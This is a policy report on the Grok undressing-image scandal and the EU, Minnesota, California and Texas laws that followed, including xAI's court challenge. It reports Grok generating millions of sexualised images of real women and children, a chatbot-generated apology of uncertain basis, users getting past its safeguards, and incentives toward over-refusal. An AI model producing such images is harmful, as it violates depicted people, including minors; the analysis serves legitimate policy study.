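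Unlike China, the EU prescribes no test questions or refusal rate. Their priorities are also almost reversed, since the EU does not count subversion among its risks and China's standard has no separate entry for biological weapons or malware.

The EU's rules also have no equivalent of China's cap on refusing harmless questions, so a cautious company could refuse ordinary questions about viruses. Customers might complain, but the refusals wouldn't by themselves breach the systemic-risk rules.

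Publishing a model openly doesn't remove these duties. The Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements, but not if they pose a systemic risk. Providers of open models have fewer ways to reduce that risk, because the filters on a company's own service don't apply to downloaded copies.

As with the transparency code, the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the 2025 code. Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral were among the first 26 signatories of the 2025 code. Meta declined, while xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did sign the transparency code. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026), Markus Reinisch, its head of public policy in Europe, presented the decision as a continuation of the AI labelling Meta had announced in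 2024. xAI isn't on the list of signatories to the transparency code.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Harmful manipulation is the only one of the four risks that comes close to covering the resignation video. A single fake clip would hardly cause large-scale harm, but a model that could run a convincing disinformation campaign by itself might. Its provider could make the model refuse to imitate any head of government, or could monitor for accounts that generate thousands of political clips without restricting individual satirists.

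An image generator in the EU would have to put a machine-readable mark in the file of the poster for a lawful petition in Beijing. The poster wouldn't need a deepfake label, because it is drawn and nobody would mistake it for a photograph, and helping citizens petition a city government isn't a systemic risk. These parts of the AI Act therefore give a European provider no reason to refuse to make it.

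## Grok's undressing images and the EU ban that followed

Users of X, Elon Musk's social network, used Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, to undress women and children in ordinary photos. After the scandal, EU lawmakers added a ban to the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, general image generators offered in the EU have had to refuse such requests or prevent the images in an equally effective way. The Act's separate marking rule, Article 50, doesn't prevent such images, because a provider can mark a fake nude correctly and still supply it.

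### Eleven days of edited photos

X gave its users a feature for altering real photos with Grok on 29 December 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user could take a picture of a stranger and type requests such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", according to a wire story carried by LexisNexis. The results appeared in Grok's public replies. At the peak in early January, people did this thousands of times an hour, Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports. With most generators, someone who wants to humiliate a person has to make the picture and then find somewhere to post it, but on X a single request did both.

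On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account that acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. The post is weak evidence of what xAI's engineers had found, since a chatbot can produce an apology whether or not anyone at the company has investigated.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with the help of AI. It counted 12,995 sexualised images, or 65% of the sample, which scales up to about 3 million across all the images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more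 than 23,000 such images, as The New York Times (2026) reports.

Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X. The estimate of three million has a sampling error of only about 1% either way. The estimate for children is much less precise because it is based on 101 images, and sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definitions probably matter more than the sampling. "Sexualised" is broader than "nude" and may include a picture of someone in a bikini. According to the news aggregator Particle, in *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, CCDH also didn't assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, so the three million is not a count of victims. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This treats an estimate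 as a minimum, and every sexualised picture of an apparent child as meeting the legal definition.

The New York Times made its own count by running 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual. Its staff checked a selection by hand. The Decoder reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. This lends some support to CCDH's larger total, which also includes men and children and covers two more days.

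### What xAI changed, and where

| Date | Change | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | X limits the editing feature to paying users | Paying users can still undress people, and Grok's web version still produces such images for free |
| 14 January 2026 | X adds technical restrictions on edits that undress real people | The standalone Grok app reportedly still undresses them |

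Musk's first change was to charge for image generation rather than take it offline while xAI built better safeguards, as Lawfare points out. Payment may deter some people, since it can link an account to a name, but the change didn't make Grok refuse any subscriber requests it would have accepted before. Futurism, citing Wired, describes a gap in the web version.

The second change did aim at refusals, but its coverage was patchy. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the standalone app remained a problem, and that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still online on 15 January. A week later, BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cited reporting by Politico that X's measures didn't apply to Grok's built-in assistant. A company that builds safeguards into one product's filters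 has to repeat the work for every other product that uses the same model.

According to Particle, X banned edits that put real people in revealing clothing, apparently everywhere, and blocked the feature by location where such images are illegal. If the location block worked as described, the same service refused a request in one country and accepted it in another because of local law.

That would be more direct evidence of the law's influence than most comparisons between Chinese and American models, because the service stays the same. But a company's announcement doesn't show how Grok actually behaved, and the gaps in the app and the assistant are a reason to doubt that it followed the announced rules closely.

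Grok's safeguards were so weak partly because of staffing. Its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites from the Washington Post, while an outside estimate puts its users at 83.5 million a month by the end of that year. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. People suing xAI also allege, among other things, that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and lacked safeguards that are standard in the industry. Courts may not accept these allegations.

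### The laws that authorities used

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires very large platforms to manage the risks they create. The DSA doesn't forbid generators from producing particular images. The investigation will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before launch (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA impose the duties to assess and reduce risk (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026).

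The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December 2026, according to Vergnolle. Two better-known steps against X concern other matters and left the Grok inquiry open. In December 2025, before the images appeared, the Commission fined X over its paid verification badges, among other things. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to correct DSA violations, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports.

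In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom acted under the Online Safety Act, which also places duties on online services. Ofcom first made "urgent contact" with X and xAI about sexualised images of children, according to Zeale's *Global backlash mounts over Musk's Grok AI flooding X*, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. French ministers reported X to criminal prosecutors and called the content "manifestly illegal". By March, French prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. Platform regulators would not normally have to consider such a motive.

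California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI under state law on 14 January and followed it with a cease-and-desist letter. India's technology ministry sent X a formal notice demanding that it remove obscene material and report on its compliance. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks. A national block also stops harmless uses of a chatbot, but it takes effect at once and doesn't require proof that a risk assessment was inadequate.

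xAI made both changes before the Commission opened its formal case, so the case can't have caused them. Governments had been complaining since the first week of January (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*). Fear of government action and bad publicity are both plausible motives.

### From the scandal to Regulation 2026/1744

Members of the European Parliament called for a ban in mid-January, and the Commission said it was looking into the matter, according to BABL AI. The members could attach the ban to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill already under negotiation that was meant mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its duties.

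In April, in *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), the German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch welcomed the proposed ban but warned that careless drafting could also prohibit legitimate uses. The Council, which represents the member states, and Parliament reached a provisional deal in May. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) shows that the deal already distinguished between systems made to produce the banned content, systems sold without reasonable safety measures, and the use of systems to produce that content. Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57. The package entered into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

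*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to Article 5(1) of the AI Act, which lists forbidden practices. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. It applies to images, video and audio, so a sexual recording in a cloned voice can fall under it. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in an existing EU directive. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, include wholly synthetic material, so the child need not be real.

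Paragraph (1a) narrows both points. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the full text, which lists three ways a breach can occur.

| Route | Who is responsible | What an authority has to show |
|---|---|---|
| A system made for the purpose | Provider | Generating or manipulating such material is the system's intended purpose |
| A system without adequate safeguards | Provider | Such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the safeguards fall short |
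| Use for the purpose | Deployer | The deployer used the system in order to generate or manipulate such material |

An app advertised as a clothes remover falls under the first route, at least if it doesn't collect consent. Image generators such as Grok fall under the second. The outcome has to be reproducible, so a single strange result wouldn't be enough, but thousands of users getting the same result from the same short prompt would presumably meet that condition easily.

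Paragraph (1a) limits the third route to deployers, which leaves out people acting in a purely personal capacity. Stanciuc describes the ban more broadly, as covering anyone who uses an app to make the forbidden images. A photographer who undresses a client's picture for a website could be a deployer, while a teenager who does it at home probably isn't, though national criminal law may well apply. The ban also doesn't apply to deployers who use a generator with weak safeguards for something lawful, or who get a forbidden image by accident.

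### Consent, identity and what the ban leaves out

Under point (ba), consent must be explicit, informed and specific to "that generation or manipulation". Someone who posed for a nude photo or agreed to one fake has not thereby consented to another fake. A company that offers a system intended for sexual images of real people should include among its safeguards a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. China's deep synthesis rules are much less demanding and only require a prompt to the user.

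Live verification like ByteDance's for Seedance 2.0 might meet the European demand when users want pictures of themselves. A couple who want a picture together would both have to be verified. Intimate pictures are a small and embarrassing part of a general image generator's business, so refusing them all costs far less than building a consent system.

The ban applies only if the person is identifiable and the depiction is realistic. Realism concerns the face, voice or body rather than the scene, so setting a nude image of a real colleague on the moon doesn't avoid the ban. The body doesn't have to match the person's real one, and it usually won't, because a generator working from a clothed photo has to make up what the clothes cover. Cartoonish and physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban, as do nudes of invented adults.

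The recitals list other uses that remain lawful:

- Virtual try-on apps may show a user in new clothes, provided no intimate parts are exposed or the person has given explicit consent.
- Medical tools may simulate a patient's anatomy with consent, and doctors may use them exceptionally when a patient can't consent, as in an emergency.
- Editing software may brighten an existing intimate picture or change its background. Paragraph (1b) excludes edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the nature of the sexual activity shown.

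The ban is harder to apply to swimwear. It covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, but the recitals exclude partly nude pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered and no sexually explicit activity appears. Point (ba) could therefore allow a picture made with the prompt "Put her in a bikini", perhaps the most typical request of the scandal. A picture with a very small bikini might still be banned, and a picture of a child might come under point (bb) if the pose is sexual. For many adult victims, though, the EU's ban covers less than the limit X announced in January, which dealt with revealing clothing. We can't estimate how many of CCDH's three million images the new law would cover without knowing how many showed intimate parts.

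Consent is irrelevant for child sexual abuse material. The only exception is for people with a defence under national law, such as police investigating a crime. The recitals also mention red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A company can't show that its generator refuses requests for this material without trying them, and a failed test produces an illegal image. Since the defence depends on national law, a test that is lawful in one member state may be risky in another.

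### Reasonable safeguards without a pass mark

The second route depends on whether the provider has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". These must reliably prevent the forbidden material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and must correct misuse that people observe or report. According to the recitals, providers can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, filter prompts and outputs, restrict what accounts may do, look for abuse, or act on complaints.

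Refusal training is only one option on that list, so a provider could comply with a model that never refuses a request, as long as a classifier reliably blocks the prohibited output.

Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A company must meet both conditions, so it can't defend an ineffective filter by showing that its competitors' filters are no better. But the article itself refers to reliably preventing the material, which sounds stricter. Recitals help courts interpret an article but can't override it, so a provider that relies on the softer wording takes some risk.

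Neither the article nor the recitals give a number comparable to the 95% in China's safety standard. Suppose a service received three million requests for forbidden images, about the size of CCDH's estimate, and stopped 99% of them. It would still produce 30,000 such images. Under the regulation, an authority could consider that either a large reduction or a large failure.

Leaving the number out has some advantages. Companies that know the pass mark can aim just above it, and a test that is hard this year may be too easy next year, once users have shared new tricks. A standard that follows the state of the art rises as safeguards improve. It also lets an authority consider the details of each case and distinguish a filter that fails on an elaborate chain of disguised prompts from one that fails on "remove her clothes".

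Companies can't be sure which filters will count as adequate under the ban, and this uncertainty affects them unevenly. A large company can pay lawyers and testers to document why its filters were adequate, while a small one may copy whatever the market leaders do. The adequacy test would have been fairly easy to apply to Grok in January 2026, because the prompts were crude and the results were public. It will be harder to apply to a generator that refuses most attempts but lets a few through.

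The test also encourages companies to refuse too much. A company can be fined heavily if a prohibited image gets past its safeguards, but the ban carries no penalty for refusing a breast cancer charity's illustration or a customer's own beach photo. The recitals exempt many legitimate uses but don't oblige companies to allow them, so AlgorithmWatch's concern about those uses remains.

Open-weight models raise a different difficulty because users can modify them after release. The regulation's test is what a system can do "without requiring significant technical modification", and corrective measures should take the method of release into account, including open-source releases. If a downloaded image generator produces nudes of real people once someone deletes the one line that calls the filter, its provider would struggle to call that change significant. The provider has a better case if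 a user must retrain the model on thousands of pictures. Small add-on files that change a model's behaviour, which hobbyists share and anyone can install in minutes, fall between these cases. After release, the provider can't recall copies that others have downloaded, though it can still correct its own.

### Fines, enforcers and draft guidance

Breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which makes it one of the AI Act's most heavily punished offences. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two limits, as they do under the labelling duties. A nudification business with €2 million in annual sales could therefore be fined at most €140,000. That may not deter a highly profitable operator, so the power to take a system off the market could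 matter more.

According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), national market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers of the ban. The Commission's AI Office takes over when the same company or group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The Commission also supervises AI that is part of a very large platform. Grok on X seems to meet both conditions, so national authorities would have little part in a future case against xAI over Grok.

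When AI is built into a platform, the recitals make the platform's own DSA risk reports the starting point of any assessment. Vergnolle found that none of the three reports X has published mentions Grok, so supervisors who start there would learn nothing about it. One report describes child sexual abuse material as "highly adversarial" but rates its spread on X as a low risk. The AI Office can still investigate on its own, and the Commission's current inquiry could establish that platforms must cover tools like Grok in their reports.

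Companies had little official guidance when the ban took effect. The Commission published a draft supplement to its guidelines on prohibited practices that day, and comments are open until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until a final version appears, the recitals are the best guide to what "adequate" means.

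The Commission also used the DSA on the first day, asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach people through their services and what the companies have done about it. This may be the quicker way to deal with small apps whose makers are hard to find, since most users get apps from one of two stores.

### Whether the EU needed a new law

Vergnolle thinks the EU already had the powers it needed in January 2026 and should have used them vigorously. The Digital Services Act required X to identify and reduce the risks of its service, Grok was either part of that service or closely related to it, and much of the content was plainly illegal. Vergnolle also asks how the Commission will deal with disinformation or addictive design, where the law is far less clear, if it can't get a result in a case involving sexual images of children.

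The EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines, so it can reach a generator built into X but not a standalone nudification app, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out. Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led Parliament's work on the ban, told Euronews in May that people had perceived a "lacuna in the law". Kitson also reports him saying that victims previously had to seek a remedy after finding an image, whereas the ban stops it "at source".

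Each side is right about a different kind of generator. The DSA gave the Commission a way to act against X, but more than ten months later the Commission had made no decision. A second law doesn't fix slow enforcement of the first, especially when the same institution supervises both. But EU law did have a gap for standalone apps. Before the ban, EU authorities could pursue the stores and search engines that led people to such an app, and national law might punish its users, but no EU-wide rule barred its maker from offering it. Minnesota has also aimed a ban at the tools themselves, which suggests that the gap wasn't only European.

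The new law may still help in Grok's case by changing what an authority has to prove. Under the DSA, the Commission has to show that X managed a risk badly across its whole platform. The new law lets it enter a short prompt, get a forbidden image, repeat the result and ask the provider what safeguards it had, which is closer to an ordinary product test. Whether this leads to faster decisions depends on staff and political will, and Vergnolle notes that the US administration is pressing Europe to scale back DSA enforcement.

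### The classmate's photo

A general image generator in the EU should now refuse to undress a named classmate in a photo, or prevent the picture in some other way, because the classmate is identifiable, the result would be realistic, and the user has not shown that the classmate consented. If the classmate is under 18, point (bb) may apply as well, and consent would make no difference. A clothes-removing app that doesn't check consent breaks the ban by being on the market, even before anyone uploads a photo.

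A provider hasn't necessarily broken the law if its generator fails once. An authority would ask whether others could get the same result without much technical work, how the safeguards compared with the best available, and what the provider did after someone complained. The student who made the request probably isn't a deployer and would have to answer under criminal law, school rules or a civil claim.

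A European provider may generate an undressed image of an adult classmate once it has reliable proof of the classmate's explicit consent, but in China consent doesn't make an obscene image legal. Few providers of general image generators will want to collect that proof, so the request would probably be refused in both places.

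## US state laws on sexual deepfakes: from sharing an image to offering the tool

American states began regulating sexual deepfakes in 2019 by punishing the people who shared them. A few states have since begun regulating the companies whose software makes the images, which gives developers a more direct reason to make it refuse such requests. Minnesota went furthest, with a ban on nudification tools that took effect on 1 August 2026, four months before the EU's. A federal appeals court put Minnesota's ban on hold on 2 October.

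### From sharing to making

Virginia was the first state to act, adding deepfakes to its "revenge porn" law in 2019, according to MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). California followed that year with Assembly Bill 602, which set civil penalties for "creating and disclosing" such material, according to *California Clamps Down on Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography* (2019) from Assemblymember Marc Berman's office. The law required both, so someone who made a fake and kept it private wasn't liable. Texas created a criminal offence in 2023 that covers producing a deepfake as well as distributing one.

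By June 2026, 48 states had laws on sexual deepfakes, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology* (2026). That count includes states whose laws cover only AI-generated sexual images of children. MultiState also reports that just over half the states make non-consensual explicit deepfakes a crime.

Levy and Ortutay (2026) point out in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech* that most of these laws penalise a tool's users but not its maker. The laws do little for victims who can't identify the user, or whose images never circulate. In February 2026, three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they knew had nudified photos of them and dozens of others. One of them, Molly Kelley, later said in FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* that existing laws didn't prevent the problem, because the harm begins when someone creates the image.

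### Minnesota's chapter 72

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service. They must not let users nudify images or videos with it, or nudify them on a user's behalf. The law also bans anyone from advertising a nudification service.

An image is "nudified" if it shows an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person didn't show, and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the person pictured. That person can be identifiable from the image itself or from personal information displayed with it, such as a name.

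The law uses the definition of "intimate part" in Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast as well as the genital area. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office explains in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the ban applies when AI alters an image of a fully clothed person to show them in a Speedo. The typical Grok request "put her in a bikini", which the EU's ban may allow, would therefore often be illegal in Minnesota.

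Consent makes no difference under chapter 72. The law also doesn't require proof that the company knew about the image or meant its tool to produce it. A victim can sue the company for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

If users made 100,000 prohibited requests and a filter stopped 99.9% of them, that penalty could total up to $50 million for the remaining 100. A court could set a much lower figure, but a company deciding how strict to make its filter has to consider the maximum.

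The ban exempts only services that require a user's "technical skill" to nudify an image. The statute defines technical skill as a substantial application of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment in controlling the output.

### An undressing app, an image generator and a photo editor

A dedicated undressing app clearly breaks the law. The user uploads a photo and presses a button, so the exemption doesn't apply, and collecting consent forms wouldn't make the app legal. Promoting it is also illegal.

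A general image generator can also violate chapter 72, because the law applies regardless of a service's main purpose. xAI complains that the law has no "safe harbor" for companies that try in good faith to prevent these images, Levy and Ortutay report. A company could argue that it doesn't "allow" something its filters are built to block, but the statute doesn't define "allow".

If safeguards are so strong that only an expert could get a nude picture out of a generator, its owner might also be able to argue that the service requires technical skill and is therefore exempt. No court has ruled on this argument, and it would probably fail once someone posted a prompt that anyone could copy.

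Photo-editing software is exempt when a person has to do the work by hand, and the state gives Photoshop as an example of a lawful alternative. But many editors now include AI features that fill in part of a picture from a short instruction. If such a feature could replace clothes with realistic skin, it might not be exempt just because the program's other tools require skill. The company would have to make the AI feature refuse those requests, but could leave the brushes and layers unchanged.

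Open-weight image models are harder to classify. The law covers downloadable software and penalizes each unlawful download. Installing a model takes some technical ability, but the exemption concerns skill in shaping the image, which the user may not need once the model is running.

### Purpose and knowledge in California and Texas

California's Assembly Bill 621, *Deepfake pornography* (2025), concentrates on the "deepfake pornography service", which it defines as one whose primary purpose is to create digitised sexually explicit material. The law presumes that the operator of such a service knew the person shown hadn't consented, unless the operator can produce that person's express written consent. A notice telling users not to make non-consensual images is not a defence. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

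A general image generator doesn't have that primary purpose, but its developer can still be liable for knowingly facilitating, or recklessly aiding, someone who creates and discloses a prohibited image. Ignoring hundreds of complaints might be reckless, though a developer with decent filters would have a good defense. If the user never shares the image, the developer may not have aided any violation. Grok's public replies on X were different because the same service made and published the images.

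AB 621 also applies to companies whose services keep a deepfake pornography service running. Once a victim or public prosecutor sends such a company sufficient evidence, it has 30 days to stop providing those services, or the law presumes that it is aiding the violation. This could include a developer that rents its image model to an undressing app. The developer's simplest response would be to close that customer's account, which doesn't require the model to refuse anyone else's requests.

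Victims can choose statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Public prosecutors can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice, without proving actual harm.

Texas has several overlapping rules. One of them, Senate Bill 441, which the legislature passed in 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly produce or distribute a sexual deepfake without the depicted person's signed consent. An AI developer has a defence if it bans such images in terms of use that users must acknowledge and takes technical steps to prevent them. The bill's examples of these steps include training the software to identify prohibited images, filtering its output and removing such images from the training data.

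This is the closest any of these states comes to requiring general-purpose developers to build refusals. The defence depends more on effort than on results, because the bill sets no standard for how well the measures must work. Under Minnesota's law, by contrast, a company with excellent filters still risks liability for every image that gets through.

The civil part of SB 441 makes the owner of a "nudification application" liable to the person depicted if the owner knows that the person did not consent or recklessly disregards the lack of consent. The app must be primarily designed and marketed for producing such material, which excludes general-purpose generators. But the bill also covers owners of other sites and apps who recklessly facilitate the production of these images "in exchange for payment". X may have increased its exposure to this kind of claim when it limited Grok's editing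 feature to paying users in January 2026.

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 581* gives developers a choice. A company that offers a public tool for making sexual images of recognisable people must check that its users are adults and make sure that anyone whose face and body are used is an adult who agreed to it. Neither duty applies if the company bans such images and takes steps like those in SB 441. For a company with a general image generator, refusing to make these images costs much less than checking age and consent.

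Another Texas law, House Bill 149, prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child pornography or sexual deepfakes, according to Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*. Only the attorney general can enforce it. The law would almost never apply to the maker of a general-purpose image generator, because the maker can show that its system also produces millions of ordinary pictures.

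| Law | Knowledge or intent required | Reason for a general developer to train refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota chapter 72 | None | Very strong, but the law is on hold |
| California AB 621 | Knowing facilitation or recklessness, unless making such images is the service's primary purpose | Moderate, mainly to avoid looking reckless |
| Texas SB 441, criminal part | Knowing production or distribution | Strong, because technical measures are part of a defence |
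| Texas SB 441, civil part | Knowledge or reckless disregard of the lack of consent | Moderate, mainly for paid services |
| Texas HB 581 | None | Strong, because refusing avoids age and consent checks |
| Texas HB 149 | Sole intent to produce prohibited material | Almost none |

### The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is closer to the early state laws. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host user content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

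The Act sets no rules on what a generator must refuse. A stand-alone image generator with no public feed probably isn't a covered platform, since it isn't mainly a forum for users' content. A company that runs both a generator and a social network has more reason to prevent the images, because it would otherwise have to process requests to remove pictures its own software made. But it could comply with the removal duty without changing the generator.

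### xAI's free-speech challenge

xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. It accepts that the state may ban the distribution of fake nudes made without consent, but argues that chapter 72 also bans images protected by the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution. Its examples include images that the person shown agreed to or made themselves.

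How strictly courts review a law depends largely on whether it regulates speech or a product. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Content-neutral laws face an easier test and may limit somewhat more speech than strictly necessary.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that chapter 72 regulates what a tool can do and leaves people free to express the same ideas by other means. A consenting adult who wants a nude picture can take one, and a satirist can use Photoshop to depict a politician as a shirtless strongman. The state also notes that because xAI is challenging the whole law, it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. In its complaint, xAI mentions 50,000 suspended accounts and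 more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026, but gives no comparable figures for lawful images.

These arguments are serious, particularly because AI-generated child pornography has no First Amendment protection. The claim that the law ignores content is weaker, because someone has to look at the picture and see which body parts it shows to know whether a generator has broken the law. The state answers that a law can require this and still be neutral, because nudity by itself expresses no particular idea.

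The state also overstates how well the law protects satire. It says parody is exempt because a nudified image has to be realistic. But the statute's test is whether people would believe the body part belongs to the person, so a picture could meet it even if everyone knew the scene was a joke.

No court has decided whether the ban is constitutional. The district judge, Donovan Frank, refused to block it on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested it faced no urgent harm. He also found that the public interest strongly favoured the state, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Five days later he refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, as Miller reports in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026).

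The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, then granted the suspension in a single sentence without giving reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally consider a challenger's chance of winning before they suspend a law, so the judges may have had doubts about the ban.

It is also unclear whether the appeals court's block benefits other companies. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the law itself as on hold, but xAI originally asked the district court only to stop enforcement against itself, according to Frank's July order in *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (2026).

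### Does Section 230 protect generators?

Section 230, the federal law that protects services from liability for other people's content, could also limit state rules. In MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that it leaves the regulation of platforms to the federal government. He was discussing election deepfakes that users post. A company that offers an image generator has a weaker claim to protection, because the user supplies only the photo and the instruction.

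Minnesota's free-speech argument could weaken its position on Section 230. The state argues that xAI isn't speaking through Grok because users create the images and Grok only helps them. That makes xAI sound more like a host of other people's content, and Section 230 protects such hosts. To support its argument, the state quotes *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a 2019 case in which the court gave a website Section 230 immunity.

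By their express terms, neither Chapter 72 nor AB 621 applies where Section 230 provides protection. If courts extended that protection to AI-generated images, the two laws would lose much of their force against generators, though developers would still be subject to federal criminal law.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could also override these state laws with a federal one. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, and a Senate version tied it to federal broadband money. Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149, 2025) that June. In an attached statement, he wrote that state agencies should make sure Texas didn't lose federal funding if federal law barred enforcement.

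A late compromise in the Senate would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and people's likenesses, provided they didn't unduly burden AI. The deal collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for legislation to override such laws, with an exception for child-safety protections. That exception doesn't apply to the task force's lawsuits, and it might not cover Minnesota's ban, which protects adults as well as children.

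### Enforcement and refusals so far

Attorney General Keith Ellison said in August that Minnesota was enforcing the ban, but he apparently hadn't announced any penalties by the time the appeals court intervened. When FOX 9 ran a small test that month, Grok refused to undress a person in a photo and displayed a message that the request hadn't passed moderation. Other easy-to-find sites produced nude pictures and a video.

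One photo can't show how reliable Grok's refusals are or what caused them. xAI announced restrictions in January, long before the Minnesota ban. MPR News (2026) reports that xAI also told the court it would limit its services for users in the state if the law took effect. This suggests that the law influenced its plans, though such a limit could remove a whole feature and block harmless edits too.

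Private lawsuits may be putting more pressure on xAI than the state has. Five children have brought a class action in California, alleging that people used Grok to turn their photos into child pornography. Two Arkansas families have also sued over images of their daughters. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in these and other cases, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. xAI has begun suing users who it says got around Grok's safeguards.

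### The classmate's photo in three states

If Minnesota's ban came back into force, the owner of a general-purpose image generator could face a penalty of up to $500,000 when a student there used it to make a fake nude of a named classmate. The student wouldn't be liable under chapter 72, which targets the service, but could be under other laws.

In Texas, the student would commit a misdemeanour by knowingly producing the picture without consent, or a felony if the classmate was under 18. The developer would have good reason to refuse the request, because its technical safeguards would support a defence. Under California's AB 621, the developer has less reason to refuse a single request, and the student would be liable only if they shared the picture.

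A sexual deepfake of a classmate who is a minor may also count as child pornography under federal law, which applies in every state. A generator usually can't distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old in a school photo, so refusing both requests is the only safe policy.

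## US state laws on election deepfakes and on copied faces and voices

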